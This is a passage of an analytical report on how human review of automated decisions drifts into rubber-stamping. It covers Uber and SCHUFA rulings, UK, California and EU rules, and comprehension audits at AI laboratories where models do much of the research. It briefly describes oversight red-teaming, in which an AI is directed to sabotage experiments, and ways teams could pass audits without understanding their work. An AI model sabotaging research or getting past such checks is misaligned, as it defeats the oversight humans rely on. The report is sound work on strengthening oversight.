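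Uber also refused to explain how its automated decisions worked, arguing that the information would help fraudsters and competitors. The court did not accept a complete refusal. In October 2023, Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Uber will challenge the fine. The company says that its current policies include human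 review and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts automatically.

The authority's finding, even if it survives the challenge, is of limited help with oversight drift because it concerns decisions in which nobody took part. The appeal court had to judge whether the people who took part made any difference, and an organisation whose oversight had drifted would face the same question.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

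SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused credit to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. But the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ risked having nobody who could explain the refusal.

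In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that if the score were only a preparatory step, companies could get around Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting a decision between them. The court also noted that a low score led the lender to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

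Verfassungsblog points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores and did not measure this itself. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the case then returned to the German court, which had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan.

Even an accurate refusal rate would not show whether a human decided. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 970. At North Bank, officers refuse the 970 because of their scores, without opening the files. At South Bank, officers read every file and find debts in 970 that would have led them to refuse without the score. Someone could tell the banks apart by giving other officers at each bank the same files without the scores. If North Bank's officers now refused only 400 and South Bank's still refused 950, the score had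 determined most of the refusals at North Bank but made little difference at South Bank.

The Court of Justice did not define "strongly", so it is unclear how Article 22 would apply to South Bank. It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to a lender that calculates its own scores. The same reasoning could apply, because such a lender could also call its software's score a preparatory step. But the court was worried about a gap that arises when two companies share a decision, whereas an applicant to a single lender at least knows whom to challenge.

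### Tests in the UK, California and the EU AI Act

Newer laws specify in more detail what a reviewer has to do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The act allows automated decisions with significant effects in most cases, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, first written before the act, reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to reject it.

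California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses have to comply from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those on loans, jobs and housing. If technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, the business has to notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business avoids these duties if its reviewers know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

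Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

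| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What they must examine | What they must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to judge the case competently | All relevant data | The decision |
| UK act and ICO guidance | How to interpret the recommendation | The recommendation, its input data and other relevant factors | The decision, against the recommendation |
| California rules | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | The decision |
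| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | The system's operation and output | The output, which they can disregard or reverse, and whether the system keeps running |

These rules would treat the drifted loan team differently from case to case. An officer who presses approve-all without opening a file hasn't analysed it, so the lender would fail California's test for that application. It would probably pass for the 30 doubtful applications that get 12 minutes each. The applications that get 19 seconds are harder to classify. The replacement officers learned to use the tool, so they know how to interpret its output, but they may be unable to tell when it is wrong. California's wording on knowledge is hard to apply to them, while they would arguably lack the competence that the EU guidelines and Article 26 require.

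The rules also differ in the evidence an organisation has to keep. Under the GDPR, it must be able to show that it complies, and Uber lost partly because it could not. The UK has kept this duty. California's definition of human involvement doesn't list any records, but a business relying on it would struggle to defend itself without some. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, generally for at least six months. That is a short time for detecting drift, because a lender that kept logs for only six months could not compare this March's override rate with last March's.

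### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) does not interpret the law, so it can't settle what counts as meaningful human oversight in court, but it gives more practical advice than the statutes. It proposes a presumption of automation where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and set up oversight to match.

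The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to relevant information, freedom to overrule the system, and what the research calls "fitting intentions". Together with time and expertise, which the EDPS discusses separately, the first three largely match the usable override. The fourth adds a requirement, because a reviewer may have everything she needs to catch errors and still not try to.

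The EDPS illustrates this with Robodebt, an Australian system that compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded the number issued. The EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers may therefore be a poor safeguard against errors that benefit their employer.

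Employers can also discourage overrides more directly. Poland's rules already made it hard to change an unemployed person's profile, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits to check that oversight works. Auditors should look at how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether they should record their own judgement before seeing the output. The EDPS also suggests having two people assess the same case without seeing each other's answers, and inserting simulated anomalies into the work, as airports do with fictional weapons.

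Where an organisation can review only a sample of decisions, the EDPS advises it to review more of those in which the system has low confidence. This is sensible, but the organisation still needs random sampling as well, to find errors the system makes with high confidence. The EDPS acknowledges that a wrong decision may do harm before anyone reviews it, and that people outside the sample get no protection.

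### Whether the law should rely on reviewers

All of these rules assume that a suitable person in the right conditions can supervise the system. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). In the passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, he calls it "an uninterrogated assumption" and argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms, which look legitimate because a person will check them. If that person can't reliably find the errors, he says, the algorithm remains unsafe and the agency can avoid responsibility for the harm.

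A weak review requirement can leave claimants better or worse off, depending largely on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose a benefits agency's clerks wrongly refuse 30 of every 1,000 claims. Software would wrongly refuse 60, and a reviewer would catch 10 of those mistakes. If the agency would have adopted the software anyway, requiring review spares 10 people a wrongful refusal. If it could adopt the software only by promising human review, 50 people are wrongly refused instead of 30.

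Green proposes shifting from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm's use.

People sometimes do supervise systems well. The Allegheny screeners rejected wrong scores more often than correct ones, and in another US county, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when social workers could consult a score. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. But the review also found gains where the AI alone was not better than the people. These results support Green's demand for evidence before adoption more than they support giving up on human reviewers.

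The Uber case suggests that a promise of human review is harder to use as a loophole when sham reviews have legal consequences. Because the law required real human involvement, three drivers could argue that Uber's review was a sham, and they won. This protection depends on enforcement, however, and few people who lose an account or a loan go to court.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also criticise how lawmakers use reviewers, but take no position on whether people or algorithms should make a decision. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the idea that "men are better at" some things and "machines are better at" others. Lawmakers notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, assuming that the strengths of both will combine. But the combination creates problems, such as automation bias, that neither the person nor the software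 would have alone.

They also point out that a human can be involved for many reasons besides correcting errors, such as justifying the decision, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility or slowing the process down. Correcting errors requires evidence and time, while protecting a driver's dignity requires listening to him. Uber's interview with the fourth driver may have served his dignity without making the decision any more accurate. If lawmakers don't specify which role they want, an organisation can meet the requirement with whichever is cheapest.

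Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers regulate the whole system of people and software, taking lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. The rules would cover the technology, the limits of human attention, and the organisation around both. For the loan team, a regulator would examine the reject button, but also the number of applications per officer, the same-day target and the hiring policy, which all contributed to the drift.

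This approach also works for decisions that people couldn't review one by one. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, a summary of a pending Dutch lawsuit, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically. A person could hardly approve every ride offer while the passenger waits, but a regulator could examine how the system sets pay across thousands of rides.

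Close inspection would be expensive. A regulator can inspect a few dozen nuclear reactors closely, but far more organisations have supervised decision systems, and inspectors would need to understand lending in one and medicine in the next. A refused applicant may also find a rule about the whole arrangement harder to enforce than a right against automated decisions. Lawmakers could keep that right and reserve detailed inspections for systems that affect many people.

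### Which rules would catch a gradual decline

Article 22 applies to each decision separately. If the lender's officers examined files in 2024 but only clicked through them in 2026, the 2026 refusals could breach it even though the lender never changed its software. The legal standard therefore covers oversight drift, but somebody has to notice the breach. Neither a refused applicant nor a patient with a denial letter can tell whether anyone read the file. The complaint that led to Uber's 2026 fine came from an association representing more than 170 drivers, who could compare experiences. Enforcement can also be very slow, as that complaint dates from 2020.

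California's test also depends on what reviewers actually do, but the business applies the test to itself first. A business whose reviewers have gradually stopped making the decisions is likely to believe that they are still involved. If it does, it won't notify applicants or offer them an opt-out, so they have no reason to suspect that no human decided.

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns how a system is designed. An override button that works in 2027 will probably still work in 2030, but by then the officers who knew how to judge an application may have left. Article 26 is more useful here because it requires the organisation to assign competent people for as long as it uses the system. It also requires the organisation to monitor how the system operates, but a lender could do this by carefully tracking the software's performance without collecting any data about its officers.

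The ICO's guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. An organisation could show genuine assessment with results from blind re-review or planted cases, but not with its approval rate.

None of these rules requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' catch rate repeatedly, and neither do the state laws on doctors' review of insurance denials. The bank rules on overrides mostly address reviewers who disagree too often. The EDPS's regular external audits could fill this gap if auditors compared each year's catch rate and caseload with those from when the organisation introduced the system, not just with the previous year's. Auditors would also need results from throughout the year, since a lender that knows the audit date can give its officers fewer files that week.

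## Checking that people understand AI-written work at AI laboratories

An AI laboratory can check whether people understand AI-written work by asking those who approved it to explain it. It often can't test them by planting an error in research, as a lender can with a loan proposal, because nobody yet knows what the experiment will show. Checking people's understanding has become a practical concern because laboratories now report that their models do much of the work of building the next models.

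### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, Anthropic later found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

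OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The intervention figure relies on an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and it leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the hardest to supervise.

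### Who did the work and who understood it

Suppose two researchers each ask Claude for a program that removes duplicate documents from training data. One reads the program, notices that it treats translations as duplicates and has Claude fix it. The other checks only that the program ran without errors, then approves it. Claude led both tasks, and both researchers supervised and approved the work, so both count equally towards the 26%.

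OpenAI's intervention figure comes closer to measuring understanding, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether a researcher understood the code or was just reacting to a failure. Someone who sees an error message and tells the agent to try again has intervened without learning anything about the method. A fall in interventions would be as ambiguous as a fall in overrides.

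The amount of agent work also limits how closely anyone can follow it. If OpenAI's researchers spent the whole day checking their agents, they would have about 2.6 hours for each eight-hour day of agent work (8 ÷ 3.1). That could be plenty, since an agent may spend hours waiting for a training run, but researchers also have other work to do.

Some staff say they have lost track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who on some days had "no idea what I've been up to". Bodkin and colleagues chose these quotes to support their proposal, so the quotes don't show how common the problem is. But Anthropic also found, in research on its own workforce, that some worried about losing technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

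The laboratories have openly decided to hand over more of the work, but oversight drift could still follow without changing either company's figures.

### An oral examination for research teams

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit, in which independent auditors question people about a contribution they are responsible for. A contribution is a piece of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions, and it may include hundreds of code changes. The person who directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, regardless of how much an AI system did.

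The auditors first learn the laboratory's systems, because they need roughly the expertise of the people they will question. They then select some contributions at random and others because of a warning sign, such as a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers comment less. Before telling a team that they have selected its work, they read the code, the results and the records of the team's decisions. If they find good evidence that people understood a contribution, they can drop it, unless they selected it at random.

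The team gets short notice of a meeting that lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on vague answers. The team needs to understand the design, the code and the process it followed thoroughly, and to know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does internally, which researchers often can't do.

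The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the laboratory must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team shows that it has filled the gap. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause remains in force during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. If the team doesn't hold the meeting in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

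Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader says it excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, the team finds that the software instead gives unfinished runs the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The leader doesn't know whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit. Colleagues had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed, so the laboratory's ordinary records would have shown no problem.

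In the second case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first one and hasn't entered the problem in the bug tracker. He still passes the check, because he knows what he did and knows that he didn't find the cause. A pass therefore means that people can explain their work, not that the work is correct.

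This distinction will be hard to apply consistently. Another auditor could reasonably treat the engineer's inability to justify his decision as a gap in understanding. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that two auditors should agree on at least 90% of their ratings in a pilot, but this target is too easy to meet if nearly everyone passes. Two auditors who each passed a random 95% of topics would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) without listening to any answers. Checking how often both auditors fail the same topics would be more informative.

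### How many audits are enough

If a share *q* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a 10% failure rate and 22 audits, the chance is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The table gives the number of audits needed at other failure rates, assuming failures are independent.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
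|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every team that lacks understanding. If they recognise only 70% of them, a 10% failure rate looks like 7%, and 22 audits have about an 80% chance of finding a failure. The laboratory would need 32 audits to have a 90% chance again.

Even with perfect auditors, 22 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13% (at 95% confidence), so they would not prove that understanding is good. Finding one failure doesn't show that understanding has declined either, because 22 audits have about a two in three chance of finding at least one failure even if the failure rate has always been 5%. To detect a gradual decline, a laboratory would have to compare results over several quarters. Bodkin and colleagues would also count the minor gaps that auditors find in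 teams that pass. These should be more common than failures, so a change in their number would show up sooner.

### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied whether human review is declining in open-source AI projects, whose review histories are public. Across 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, they compared early 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. The final quarter had about 162,000 merged pull requests. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

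Bodkin and colleagues also separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. They call these accounts "fleet operators" because such accounts submit work through automation tools. However, they identified the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI had written the code.

The share of merged pull requests with a human review in June 2026 depends on how one averages the repositories.

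| | Every pull request counts equally | Repositories weighted by number of regular contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Detected AI use | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| High-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The gap between pull requests with and without detected AI use disappears in the second column. This can happen when projects differ in size. For example, suppose a project with 100 contributors merges 1,000 AI-written pull requests and reviews 80% of them, while a project with five contributors merges 500 and reviews half. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 70%. Weighting by contributors gives 79%, because the second project has so few of them. The first figure is better for judging how much code escaped review, and the second for judging how a typical contributor's project works. Together, the two measures suggest that most of the gap comes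 from a few projects that merge a lot of AI-written code with little review.

The high-volume accounts got less review than other accounts by either measure, but the evidence that their review rate has declined is weaker. When every pull request counts equally, their rate fell from about 49% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Weighted by contributors, it was between 37% and 45% in early 2024, so the later figure of 44% is not a decline. The fall in the unweighted rate still matters because these accounts' share of merged pull requests tripled to about 15%, and most of the extra work had no human review.

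Reviewers also wrote 54% fewer comments per thousand lines on pull requests without detected AI use in June 2026 than in early 2024. But the average reviewed pull request became about 65% longer, so the number of comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.4 to 1.1. Pull requests with detected AI use also got about 1.1 comments each in June 2026. The fall in comments per line probably exaggerates the loss of attention, because the line counts include files that software generates automatically, which reviewers have good reason to skip.

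The comparison may also miss some differences, because many AI tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end, but some of the other 83% also contained AI-written code.

### Passing without having understood

A team could rehearse for an audit. Short notice makes this harder, and follow-up questions like the one about unfinished runs should expose memorised answers. Auditors also look for documents from the time of the work, but a coding agent can write a convincing record of a design decision in seconds. Answers to questions the team couldn't have predicted are therefore better evidence of understanding than a well-kept file.

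Understanding that people gain after approval is harder to deal with. A researcher might approve a change on Monday without reading it, then study it on Thursday because it has broken something. If auditors question her a month later, she can explain it well. Bodkin and colleagues ask people to disclose any answer that relies on something they learned afterwards, and tell auditors to judge what the team understood at the time. But people may not remember when they learned something, and a researcher who understood her work in March may have forgotten the details by June. The laboratory could reduce both problems by choosing a few contributions at random on the day of approval and questioning the approvers before the work takes effect.

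The proposal also lets a team pass if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one member gives an adequate answer. This is reasonable, since few researchers understand every part of a large project. But four people who each understand a quarter of it could pass unless the auditors ask how the parts interact. The person who approved the work might also understand none of it and leave the answers to her colleagues. The auditors could prevent this by questioning her alone first.

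If the only person who understands an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the staff who keep building on it about two months to learn it. This may be hard for staff who have relied on AI throughout, since programmers who used an AI assistant learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if AI systems can check it better. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has proved AI review adequate for AI research, and that automated safeguards are also code that somebody has to understand. The second reply is stronger, because if one model writes a safeguard and another approves it, a person who understands neither the safeguard nor the review has no independent way to tell whether both models made the same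 mistake. This supports auditing safeguards and other critical systems first, but it is a weaker reason to pause a release over a routine tool whose faults would be easy to notice.

### The cost and the missing trial

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months. Not counting onboarding and setting up access, the auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours, or about 45 per audit, and the laboratory's staff would spend about 150, or about seven per audit. A large laboratory could easily spare the staff time, but it may struggle to find independent auditors who know enough about its research.

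These estimates leave out the delay when a failure pauses a release, which could be the largest cost. The pilot wouldn't measure this delay either, because its results wouldn't oblige the laboratory to pause anything. A laboratory racing a competitor would have reason to weaken the grading, and auditors who depend on that laboratory for access or income might go along with it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the laboratory can't choose its auditor.

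Nobody has yet reported a field trial of comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps in understanding, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was bad at finding ignorance. The pilot could help separate these explanations by including a test with a known answer, much like a planted case. Some volunteers would present a contribution they had built themselves, while others would present one they had first seen two days earlier. If auditors who didn't know which group each volunteer was in passed both groups equally often, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

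### Tracing a defect back through the checks

A laboratory can also start from mistakes it has already found. Bodkin and colleagues discuss an existing proposal for this, called an oversight effectiveness retrospective. The organisation collects these defects and examines how much human and automated review each had received, how serious it was and how long it took to discover.

Suppose a fault in a data filter has spoiled a training run. The laboratory finds the change that introduced the fault, then looks at what each check did. The tests may not have covered the fault, the AI reviewer may have flagged it and been ignored, and the human reviewer may have approved the change without comment. The laboratory can then see which check to repair. An audit would have shown only whether the team could explain the filter, and a team that understood its design could still have missed the fault.

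To tell whether silent approval lets more defects through, the laboratory has to compare the defects with all the changes it made. Suppose reviewers approved 700 of 1,000 changes without comment, and 28 of the 40 defects were in those 700. The defect rate is then 4% both for these changes and for the 300 that reviewers commented on. Even a difference between the two rates might only mean that reviewers had commented more on risky changes.

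Retrospectives depend on someone finding the defect, which may happen long after a model has been trained on faulty data. Bodkin and colleagues therefore regard them as lagging indicators. Audits can reveal a gap in understanding before it causes a defect, but nobody knows how often such gaps cause defects. A laboratory that used both could check whether contributions with poor audit grades later had more defects. It would probably need several years of audits, because 22 audits with two failures would be too few to show a difference.

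Neither method directly tests whether people would catch deliberate sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues describe another proposal, oversight red-teaming. An organisation directs an AI system to undermine the organisation's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and checks whether its normal oversight detects this. They note that the proposal mainly tests automated oversight, but a laboratory could also record whether the responsible researcher noticed.

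### Outside reviewers inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Auditors testing whether staff understand their own work would need much the same access, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes such tests.

The outside assessment that Anthropic allowed in autumn 2026 was about speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that human researchers remained in control. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A researcher could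 honestly give that estimate even if she could not explain most of what she had produced.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that the assessment was separate from the promised embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had removed a lot of detail from the published version, which made METR's work harder for others to check. Comprehension audits would be hard to check for the same reason, since a report on what a team failed to understand would also reveal what the team was building.

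Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for automated research, but it concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Whether a laboratory has crossed this threshold does not show how well its staff understand the work they approve. To check that, Anthropic could have the next outside reviewers who interview its researchers ask each of them to explain one recent contribution, chosen at random.
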